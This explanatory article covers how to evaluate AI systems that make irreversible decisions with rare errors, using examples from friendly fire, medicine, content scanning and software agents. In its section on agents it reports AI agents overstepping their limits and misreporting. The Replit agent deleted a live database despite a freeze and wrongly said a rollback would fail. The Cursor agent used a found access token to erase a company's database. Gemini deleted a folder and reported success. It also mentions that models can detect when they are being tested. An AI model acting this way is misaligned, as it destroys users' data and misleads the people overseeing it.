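# How to evaluate AI systems on irreversible decisions with rare, hard-to-label errors

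## Why some errors are hard to measure

Developers usually describe an AI system's reliability by its error rate, the share of test cases in which its answer differs from the correct one. This works well enough for a spam filter, whose mistakes are common and do little harm, but poorly for an *irreversible decision*, one whose harm nobody can undo, or can undo only through a loss nearly as great as the harm itself. Examples include firing on an aircraft, sending a seriously ill patient home, reporting a user to the police and deleting a company's database. AI systems now make or shape decisions of all these kinds. The people who deploy them need to know how often a *harmful error* will occur, a wrong decision of a kind that the evaluators defined before testing.

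### From a radar track to a missile launch

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending a carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and anti-ship missiles fired by Houthi forces in Yemen, while Navy jets were returning to the carrier. Jets and missiles both appear on the cruiser's screens as tracks, moving points to which the crew assigns an identity. The crew had two systems for identifying friendly tracks. Link 16 is a data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, and Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) recognises friendly aircraft by their transponders. Both had been failing on and off for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down.

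Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that two approaching F/A-18 Super Hornets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew mistook one for an anti-ship cruise missile, and the ship fired at both. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", and almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire.

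People using faulty equipment applied the label, and none of the published accounts describes an AI classifier. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error largely to poor joint training and a lack of backup among the crew. If a classifier had displayed the label "missile" instead, what evidence would have shown the captain that it could be trusted?

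The best evidence would be a long record of earlier tracks, each with its label and the object's true identity, collected on nights like that one, when the data link was dropping out and IFF was unreliable. Anyone could then count how often a friendly jet had been labeled a missile. Such a record hardly ever exists, for four reasons.

### Four difficulties

**Irreversibility** rules out learning by trial and error. A shopping site can show a new page to some customers and withdraw it if sales fall, but a navy cannot test a classifier by letting it fire. The problem also applies to AI agents that can use tools. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot, whose wrong answer a user can notice and discard, with such an agent, whose wrong step changes something outside the conversation and may limit later corrections. Simulation avoids part of the problem, but only for the conditions its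 builders anticipated. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that deliberately provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

**Rare errors** may not appear in a test at all. If a system makes a harmful error once in 100,000 decisions, a test of 1,000 decisions has a 99% chance of containing no such errors. A system with a hundred times the error rate would still have more than a one-in-three chance of making no errors in the same test, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two.

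Some errors are hard to measure because the test includes no situation in which they can occur. In tau-bench, a widely used simulation of customer service, AI agents look up customers and change their orders. One lookup tool returns the first customer whose name and zip code match, and in the released retail tasks no two customers share both. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks. When the lookup returned the added customer first, 13 agents changed that customer's records or used that customer's payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about one in five. On the original tasks, the measured rate of this error would have been zero. These rates apply only when two customers share a name and zip code, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often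 that happens in a real shop.

Evaluators can't reliably score a system if they disagree about the **ground truth**, the answer they treat as correct. On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", but the Pentagon would not call it friendly fire. Someone who counts friendly-fire incidents from official statements must decide whether to include this one.

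Mistakes in an answer key can make a system's rare errors impossible to measure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench because an earlier check had found flawed labels, ambiguous instructions and similar faults. On the remaining 26 tasks, the agents scored higher and their stated confidence matched their results better, because a wrong key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. A key that is wrong in one case in a hundred can't be used to measure an error that occurs once in ten thousand.

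**Late or missing outcomes** make errors hard to detect. A patient sent home in error may go to another hospital or to none, so the first hospital may never learn of the mistake. Medicine has partial remedies. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how a public database of adverse events helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for the group most affected. By contrast, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, found that their results had not been validated against incidents in real deployments.

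A known outcome can also be misleading. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in which an agent should sometimes decline to act, includes a case where an agent went ahead with a $5 million transfer that failed only because the account held too little money. Anyone who checked only the final balance would have recorded no harm.

Rarity and difficulty of labeling also make each other worse. Measuring a rare error requires a very large sample, which is affordable only if each case is cheap to label, and disputed cases are expensive to label.

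### Four settings

*Combat identification* means deciding whether a detected object is friend, enemy or neither, often within minutes or seconds. Mistaking a friend for an enemy can kill people on one's own side, as when American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, while missing an enemy can let an attack through.

*Medical triage* is the sorting of patients by urgency. Its most feared error is *under-triage*, rating a case as less urgent than it is. The closest broad evidence is about medical advice in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked. This figure doesn't measure under-triage, because a harmful answer may have nothing to do with urgency.

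In *content moderation*, online platforms and, increasingly, AI companies screen what people post or type. A company can restore a deleted post, but it can't control what happens after it reports someone to the police. The cases that matter most, such as real threats of violence, are a tiny share of the traffic, and careful readers can disagree about whether a message is a real threat.

*Software agents* are programs built on language models that can delete files, send messages or pay for things. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In *AgentAbstain*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash received an instruction that began with archiving a single file and ended with deleting everything in the documents folder. It carried out the whole instruction, destroying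 the archive it had just made, and reported success. Logs show such actions clearly, but they seldom record the assumption behind them, which an evaluator needs to judge whether the user wanted the result.

### The confusion matrix and its measures

Evaluators in all four settings start with a confusion matrix, a table that compares a system's labels with the correct ones. In this invented example, a classifier has labelled 10,000 radar tracks.

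| | Really a missile | Really something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "missile" | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| Not labelled "missile" | 5 | 9,801 | 9,806 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow directly from the counts:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of real missiles that the system detects: 95 / 100 = 95%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of other objects that the system wrongly flags: 99 / 9,900 = 1%.
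- The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of cases in real use that truly belong to the class: 100 / 10,000 = 1%, provided that the test has the same mix as real use.
- The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 95 / 194 = 49%.

The captain who sees the label "missile" needs the last of these. In this table, just over half of the tracks with that label are something else, so a sensitivity of 95% is not in itself a good reason to fire.

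The column headings can only be applied if someone knows what each object really was. The procedure for finding this out is the *reference standard*, such as a panel of physicians or a later diagnosis. For the Gettysburg, it was a 152-page command investigation, which concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain. Nobody could repeat an inquiry of that size for 10,000 tracks.

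The total in the bottom corner is the *exposure*, the number of decisions, miles or hours over which errors could have occurred. An error rate can't be calculated without it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) illustrates this with 479 cases where self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode. The companies rank in a different order by number of events than by events per mile.

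Every figure in the table also applies only under particular *operating conditions*, meaning the users, inputs, surroundings and uses for which someone makes the reliability claim. A false positive rate measured with a working IFF system would not have applied on the night of 22 December. That night's errors were also connected, because the cruiser fired at two friendly jets within about a minute and had targeted a third, all while relying on the same faulty picture. A table that treats each track as an independent case would understate how much can go wrong in one such night. It also leaves out the relative harm of a false alarm and a miss, which affects how sure the system should be before it applies the label.

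### What average accuracy leaves out

Benchmarks most often report accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right. In the table, accuracy is (95 + 9,801) / 10,000, or 98.96%. A classifier that never labelled anything a missile would miss every missile but still score higher, at 99%, because it would get the other 9,900 tracks right.

Balancing the test set would fix that problem, but an average would still hide how severe the mistakes are. Rabanser and colleagues note that a mean success rate treats a formatting slip and the deletion of a user's files alike. They exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still average well. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the same point about long-tailed losses, where a few events cause most of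 the damage and the mean no longer describes what matters. Only two of the 40 agent benchmarks in the *Taxonomy* survey explicitly weight harm by its severity.

High accuracy is useful but limited evidence of reliability. More capable models tend to make fewer mistakes, and a system that fails ordinary cases should not be trusted with dangerous ones. But Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability, by which they mean consistency between runs, tolerance of small changes in the task and well-founded confidence. The newest models did break safety rules markedly less often, and serious violations were rare. This is good for users, but it makes the errors that evaluators most need to count harder to find.

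Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year, but that no combination of methods ensured the reliability that critical domains require. Tests of agents were few and followed no common standard. Developers could not give robust, quantified assurances that a system would avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Aviation regulators, by contrast, work to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap" between a system's test results before release and its behaviour afterwards. In one of their examples, a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous replies. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes the test itself an unusual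 operating condition.

Models have improved since then, but the October 2026 experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that the newest Claude and GPT models still make errors when they get no sign that a request is ambiguous. Agents were given an irreversible task, such as cancelling a flight reservation, when two records matched the name in the request. If the search displayed one record but reported that two existed, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 54% of runs on average, while the newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and never went ahead. If the search returned one record and gave no sign of another, those same new models acted in 93 to 100% of runs. An evaluator who tested them only with a search that lists every match would have recorded no errors.

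## Defining the harmful error and weighing its cost

An error count depends on what the evaluator defines as an error. Rabanser and colleagues recount that engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. A reliability claim therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence gathered in those conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents don't yet meet these requirements. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it encounters web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing.

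### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. Despite a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the project's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data by hand.

In late April 2026 something similar happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which erased the company's live database in about nine seconds. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails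 fix that*, says the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it power over the whole account. The disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway then restored everything within half an hour of its chief executive reaching PocketOS's founder, using backups that Railway's own interface had shown as unavailable.

Were these irreversible errors? If a failure is a deletion that the user neither requested nor confirmed, both count. If it is a permanent loss of data, neither does. The choice can change an error rate enormously, as in this invented log of 100,000 agent sessions:

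| Definition of failure | Sessions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion that the user neither requested nor confirmed | 200 | 1 in 500 |
| The same, and it hit live data | 40 | 1 in 2,500 |
| The same, and it stopped a service for over an hour | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, and nobody could recover the data | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

A vendor could truthfully quote any of these rates. The last row is closest to what people fear, but it depends heavily on backups and luck, and one event is very little evidence. It seems better to define the failure as the unauthorised act and record the consequences separately. Rabanser and colleagues do roughly this. In one of their examples, an airline agent skips an identity check for a caller who turns out to be the real account holder. They still count a violation, because an impostor could exploit the same lapse.

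The consequences also depend on things outside the agent. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API did not. Earlier that April, in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the API now waits 48 hours too. The same command from the same agent had become reversible, so a rate of permanent loss measured in April would not apply in May. A statement of operating conditions should therefore cover what the agent can reach, what somebody can undo, and whether the backups work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season in October 2026, though the broadcaster blamed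 "the human factor". The backup failed, so the makers had to recut the season from raw footage.

### Frequency times severity

Even under a good definition, some failures are much worse than others. The usual formula for risk takes this into account:

risk = probability of a violation × expected severity when one occurs

Rabanser and colleagues base their safety score on risk, which they calculate by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations. A language model reads the record of each task and grades any violation, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average weight of 0.3, has a risk of 0.012. So does an agent that breaks a rule in only 1.2% of tasks but always at the highest weight. Most people would prefer the first agent, but the weights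 can't reflect how strongly, because they are capped at 1, which makes a destroyed database exactly four times as bad as a minor slip.

Removing the cap creates a different problem, because the average cost then depends heavily on disasters that most tests will miss. Suppose that 1% of decisions contain a small error costing 1 unit, and one decision in 10,000 contains a disaster costing 10,000 units. The true average cost per decision is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. A test of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, and the estimated average will then be about 0.01, a hundred times too low. If the test does contain a disaster, the estimate will be at least 10, which is far too high. The sample mean is correct on average over many tests, but an evaluator usually has only one, and it will probably make the system look much safer than it is.

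When losses are long-tailed, or *heavy-tailed*, the problem is hard to solve by collecting more incidents. If the chance that an incident's loss exceeds s units is 1/s^1.1 (for s of at least 1), the average loss is 11 units, yet 93% of incidents fall below that. An evaluator who expects such a tail should report the frequency of the worst class of error separately rather than rely on the average. Rabanser and colleagues similarly set a hard constraint that their safety measures must not worsen.

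### The threshold for acting

Costs also determine how sure a decision-maker should be before acting. Let p be the probability that a target is real. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, such as striking something harmless, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, leaving a real target alone, and let correct decisions have zero cost.

- Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN.

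Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false strike is 50 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for firing is a probability of 50/51, or about 98%, that the track is a missile. About 49% of the tracks that the previous section's invented radar classifier labelled "missile" were missiles. If a missed strike counts as 1 unit of harm, firing on that label would do about 25.5 units of harm on average (0.51 × 50), against 0.49 for holding fire.

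The threshold for firing depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false strike. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold drops to 2%, and the captain should now fire on the same label from the same classifier. Medicine uses the same rule, which *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives from the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one.

### The value of waiting

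Often a system can delay acting to get more information, for example by waiting for the next radar sweep, ordering a blood test or asking the user. Suppose that waiting has a loss of 0.1, on the scale where a missed strike has a loss of 1 and a false strike 50, and that it reveals whether the target is real. Acting at once is then better than waiting only if (1 − p) × 50 < 0.1, which means that p, the probability that the target is real, must exceed 99.8%. Giving up on the target is better than waiting only if p is below 10%. Between those values, waiting is best. At p = 99%, which is above the threshold for acting when waiting isn't an option, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.5, five times the loss from waiting.

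Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied this choice for pattern-recognition systems that can "reject" a case, or decline to label it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its modern form. If every wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should reject whenever the probability of its most likely label is at most 1 − c. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers unequal costs. The system should find the label with the lowest expected cost and reject if even that label costs more than rejecting. With costs of 50, 1 and 0.1, this gives the 10% and 99.8% limits again.

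Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose that a system accepts 1,000 more cases when its operator raises the permitted chance of error from 1% to 2%. If the system's probabilities are right, between 10 and 20 of those cases are errors. Adding up the errors from each such increase gives the total error rate without any labelled cases. However, checking that the probabilities are right takes labels, which limits the method's usefulness for hard-to-label errors.

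Economists reached a similar conclusion about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers development whose benefits and damage are uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with two periods. A planner who develops the land in the first period cannot undo it, while one who waits learns the true benefits before deciding whether to develop.

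Suppose that building on a valley will prove to be worth either 10 or −8, with equal probability, and that leaving it wild is worth 0. A planner who must decide for good today should build, since the average is 1. A planner who can wait will build only in the good case, and so expects 0.5 × 10 = 5. The difference of 4 is the *option value*:

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

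E is the expected value. Building now is worthwhile only if the extra benefit from starting early exceeds 4. Fisher shows that the option value is never negative and doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk.

The value of waiting can be zero. The OECD lists its conditions as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The crew of the Gettysburg might have learned very little from watching the same faulty screens for another minute, whereas a radio check with the pilots could have settled the question. Railway's 48-hour delay provides a similar option for deletions, but it requires two days' storage and helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

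### When waiting is itself irreversible

Waiting for more information sometimes does little harm if an alarm is false but great harm if it is real. A missile keeps flying while the crew checks its identity, and a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can suffer organ failure within hours, perhaps before the lab results arrive. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives thresholds that account for this difference by using separate rejection costs for true positives and true negatives.

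Suppose a false shot costs 50, a missile hit costs 500, and waiting for an answer costs 0.1. If waiting carries no other danger, the crew should fire at once only when p, the probability that the target is a missile, exceeds 99.8%. If a real missile has a 20% chance of striking before the answer comes, the expected cost of waiting becomes 0.1 + p × 0.2 × 500, or 0.1 + 100p. The expected cost of firing is 50 × (1 − p), which is smaller once p exceeds about 33%. If a real missile is certain to strike first, waiting is no better than never firing, and the threshold falls to 50/550, or about 9%.

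An evaluator therefore can't always treat "the system asked a human" as a safe outcome. When delay can kill, the definition of a harmful error has to include waiting too long.

### Net benefit and its exchange rate

The same costs can be used to score a whole system. Vickers and Elkin introduced *decision curve analysis* for this purpose in 2006, for medical tests and prediction models. Its central measure is *net benefit*, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines as follows:

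net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × w

The weight w is the odds at the threshold for acting, which equals C_FP / C_FN. It is the number of correct detections that one false alarm cancels out. Over 10,000 tracks, the radar classifier had 95 true detections and 99 false alarms, for a net benefit of 95 − 99w. Firing at every track would score 100 − 9,900w, and never firing would score 0.

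| Relative cost | Threshold | Fire on the label "missile" | Fire at everything | Never fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is 50 times as bad | 2% | 93 | −98 | 0 |
| A miss is 10 times as bad | 9% | 85 | −890 | 0 |
| Equal | 50% | −4 | −9,800 | 0 |
| A false strike is 50 times as bad | 98% | −4,855 | −494,900 | 0 |

The classifier is 98.96% accurate in every row, but the navy would do better to ignore it in the last two. For a system that outputs probabilities, the evaluator also moves the cut-off to match each threshold, so sensitivity and the false positive rate change from row to row.

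Critics can object that w looks like a technical score but hides a disputed value judgement about how many missed attackers are as bad as one dead pilot. The literature on the method concedes much of this. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the ratio "typically subjective" and expects it to differ between clinicians and between patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* goes further and describes the profit and loss as unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

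People don't have to agree on one exchange rate. *Decision curve analysis* describes the standard practice of plotting net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds. If one option is best throughout the range, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the curves cross, the crossing point shows the exchange rate at which the best option changes. For the radar classifier, that rate is w = 95/99, so anyone who thinks a false strike is worse than a miss should not fire on its label alone.

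This is a good reply, and better than reporting accuracy, which implicitly sets the rate at one to one by counting every error equally. But someone still has to choose the range of rates, and a person who believes that no number of intercepted missiles justifies killing a friendly pilot will reject every rate on the chart.

### How reliable are the agents' own probabilities?

All of these calculations need a trustworthy p. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents' stated confidence can supply one, as part of a wider attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They divide it into four dimensions:

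- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs give the same result. They ran each task five times and scored it as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successes. Five successes or five failures score 1, while three successes out of five score only 0.04. They also compared the agent's actions and its use of resources between runs.
- *Robustness* is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy. The disturbances were reworded instructions with typos and abbreviations, changed data formats, and tool faults injected with a probability of 20%.
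- *Predictability* is whether confidence matches results. Each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task.
- *Safety* is based on the risk formula above.

The tests used the 26 checked airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling. Overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, lagged behind accuracy on both benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, it improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency was particularly weak, as agents often failed tasks that they could solve on other runs. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the request was reworded.

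Results on predictability were mixed. Recent models were better *calibrated*, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their success rate. But an agent that states 70% confidence for every task, and succeeds in 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't be used to decide when it should stop and ask. That decision requires *discrimination*, meaning higher confidence on successes than on failures. Discrimination generally improved on tau-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

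The finding that reliability lags is credible but narrow. It rests on two benchmarks with one agent design for each, the newest model dates from May 2026, and the researchers chose to average the dimensions with equal weight. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but say current agents are far from perfect. They also argue that testing for severe errors and reworded instructions could have exposed Replit's weakness before release. This is plausible, but easier to say in hindsight, and the test would have to give the agent a chance to destroy something.

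A test of this size also could not confirm that an agent is right often enough to act in the strike example, where the threshold is 99.8%. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if these were independent, an agent that was right only 99% of the time, which is below the threshold, would have a 27% chance of a perfect score.

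## How base rates turn accurate classifiers into frequent false alarms

The rules for acting all depend on p, the probability that the target is real. When a system outputs only a label, p is the positive predictive value of that label. This value depends on both the system and how common the target is where the system operates, so a developer can't quote it as a fixed property of the product.

Let Se be the sensitivity, FPR the false positive rate and π the base rate. Out of N cases, πN are real targets, and the system flags Se × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N cases are something else, and the system wrongly flags FPR × (1 − π)N of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags cancels N:

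positive predictive value = Se × π / (Se × π + FPR × (1 − π))

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a classifier. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that a flagged case is real = π / (1 − π) × Se / FPR

The invented radar classifier had a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, so a flag multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 95. If one track in 100 is a missile, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 95:99, which is the 49% probability calculated earlier. The same flag is right 99% of the time if half the tracks are missiles, but less than 1% of the time if one in 10,000 is. As a rough guide, if the false positive rate equals the base rate, about half the flags will be false even when the system catches every target.

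### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On 22 March, two days into the invasion, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Another battery later classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. That incident doesn't count as a Patriot error.

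The Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles over 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Patriots engaged every missile that threatened an area they had been told to defend. Treating each missile and each sortie as one case gives this confusion matrix:

| | Enemy missile | Coalition sortie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot fired | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Patriot did not fire | 0 | 40,998 | 40,998 |
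| Total | 9 | 41,000 | 41,009 |

The false positive rate is 2 in 41,000, or about 0.005%. On these figures, a decision to fire multiplied the odds that the target was a missile by 20,500, which would be extraordinary for most classifiers. Yet *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, put the fratricide rate at 18% of engagements (2 of 11) and called it unacceptable. Both percentages are correct, but they have different denominators. Hawley's is the share of firings that hit a friend, which is one minus the positive predictive value.

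Eleven engagements are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 2 of 11, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 2% to 52%. The fratricide rate also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. With the same two aircraft lost, the rate would have been 2 of 92, or about 2%, if the Patriots had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles, and 100% if Iraq had fired none.

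A single sortie could give the system several chances to make a mistake, since more than one battery could observe the aircraft. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the field, and the Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. (Multiplying 41,000 sorties by 60 batteries gives about 2.5 million, although no battery saw every flight.) If a system wrongly fired once per million observations, it would have only an 8% chance of getting through 2.5 million independent observations without a mistake. A developer who measured errors per observation could therefore report a very low error rate and still expect to lose aircraft.

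The Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the Patriots fired on these two jets and not on the others, but it identified several faults. The coalition's IFF system, Mode IV, performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that the Tornado was not broadcasting its friendly identification. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters by radio through another battery and could not see the wider airspace. Hawley adds that earlier operational tests had revealed the Patriot's tendency to misclassify tracks, which software upgrades did not fully fix and operators' training did not cover.

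All of these faults raised the false positive rate. The base rate matters most for a separate problem, the operating rules. The Patriot's protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The Board thought this protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks. With 1,000 missiles, 1,000 friendly flights and the error rates in the table, a decision to fire would be right more than 99.99% of the time, and a crew that stopped to check each one might let missiles through. In Iraq, where the Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, trusting the software was much less justified.

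How unjustified it was depends on how much worse a false strike is than a missed missile. Under the earlier assumption that it is 50 times as bad, the Patriot should fire only if at least 98% of its firings are correct. Against nine missiles, that allows 0.18 wrong firings, or one per 228,000 sorties, about one-eleventh of the actual rate. Someone more worried about the missiles could reach the opposite view, since the coalition feared chemical warheads. On the net benefit measure, nine correct engagements outweigh two wrong ones if a false strike is less than 4.5 times as bad as a miss.

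The Army later changed its rules so that, according to Brookings, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. But the Patriots had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so a rule based on the system's label would have left both jets in the categories that crews typically engage automatically. The Board also proposed safe return corridors for aircraft, which could help even with the same classifier because batteries would have fewer friendly aircraft to judge from the radar track alone.

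### Scanning for images of child sexual abuse

Online services that scan uploads or private messages for child sexual abuse images face an even lower base rate. Suppose a service scans one billion images, of which one in a million is illegal, using a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate.

- Of the 1,000 illegal images, it flags 900 and misses 100.
- Of the 999,999,000 others, it wrongly flags about one million.

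The classifier is 99.9% accurate, but only 0.09% of its flags are correct, or about one in 1,100. If a second classifier of the same quality checked the flagged images and made its mistakes independently of the first, 810 true flags and about 1,000 false ones would remain. Their mistakes would probably overlap, though, since an innocent picture that confuses one image classifier is likely to confuse another.

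*Hash matching* avoids much of this problem. The service computes a short digital fingerprint of each image and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the whole fingerprint. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image, so it also finds altered copies, but it can match an unrelated image. Someone can also add a legal image to the list by mistake. Still, the software doesn't have to judge what a picture shows, and its false positive rate can be very low. If the rate were one in a billion, the service in the example would expect about one false flag.

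Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has listed yet, even if it shows a child who is being abused now. Finding unlisted images takes a classifier that estimates from the content whether an image is illegal. It has to distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, or abuse from a family's beach photograph, and people can also disagree about such cases. An error rate for "scanning" therefore means little unless we know which method produced it.

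Official figures exist for a later stage of the process. American companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards those that concern Germany to the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police. *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2025) states that the BKA received 205,728 of these reports in 2024 and that its staff judged 106,353 to be criminally relevant under German law. The other 48% were not. The share had changed little by June 2026, when *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported that more than 500 were arriving each day and that about half were not criminally relevant.

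Meister calls that half false reports, which is fair from the point of view of the people concerned, but the software didn't necessarily misread 48% of the images. A company may correctly report something that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany. The figure is also consistent with the invented example, in which 99.9% of flags were false, because hash matches and any checks by company staff remove many errors before a report reaches the police. The BKA's figure therefore describes the whole process. Nobody can calculate the false positive rate of any one classifier from it, because it omits the images that companies scanned and didn't report.

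Positive predictive value also depends on which outcome counts as a true positive. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president said that about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports went to the state authorities. The other 90,000 relevant reports were not necessarily mistakes, because one case may combine several reports and a report of a real crime may not contain a usable lead. In a September 2026 parliamentary question, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, Rupp, Jünger and other members of the AfD party asked the government how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to an investigation, a search, or a charge or conviction. Each of these outcomes would give a different positive predictive value for the same reports.

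The police can also make false reports. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography. The accusation was based on two legal YouTube videos, and the BKA admitted the error only after a press enquiry.

Defenders of scanning point to the number of true reports rather than their share. The German detectives' association BDK argues that a considerable part of all child pornography investigations begins with leads from providers' detection software. The BKA's president said that 75% of leads identify a suspect. The BDK supports letting companies scan voluntarily but rejects a legal duty to scan, which it considers a serious intrusion into confidential communication.

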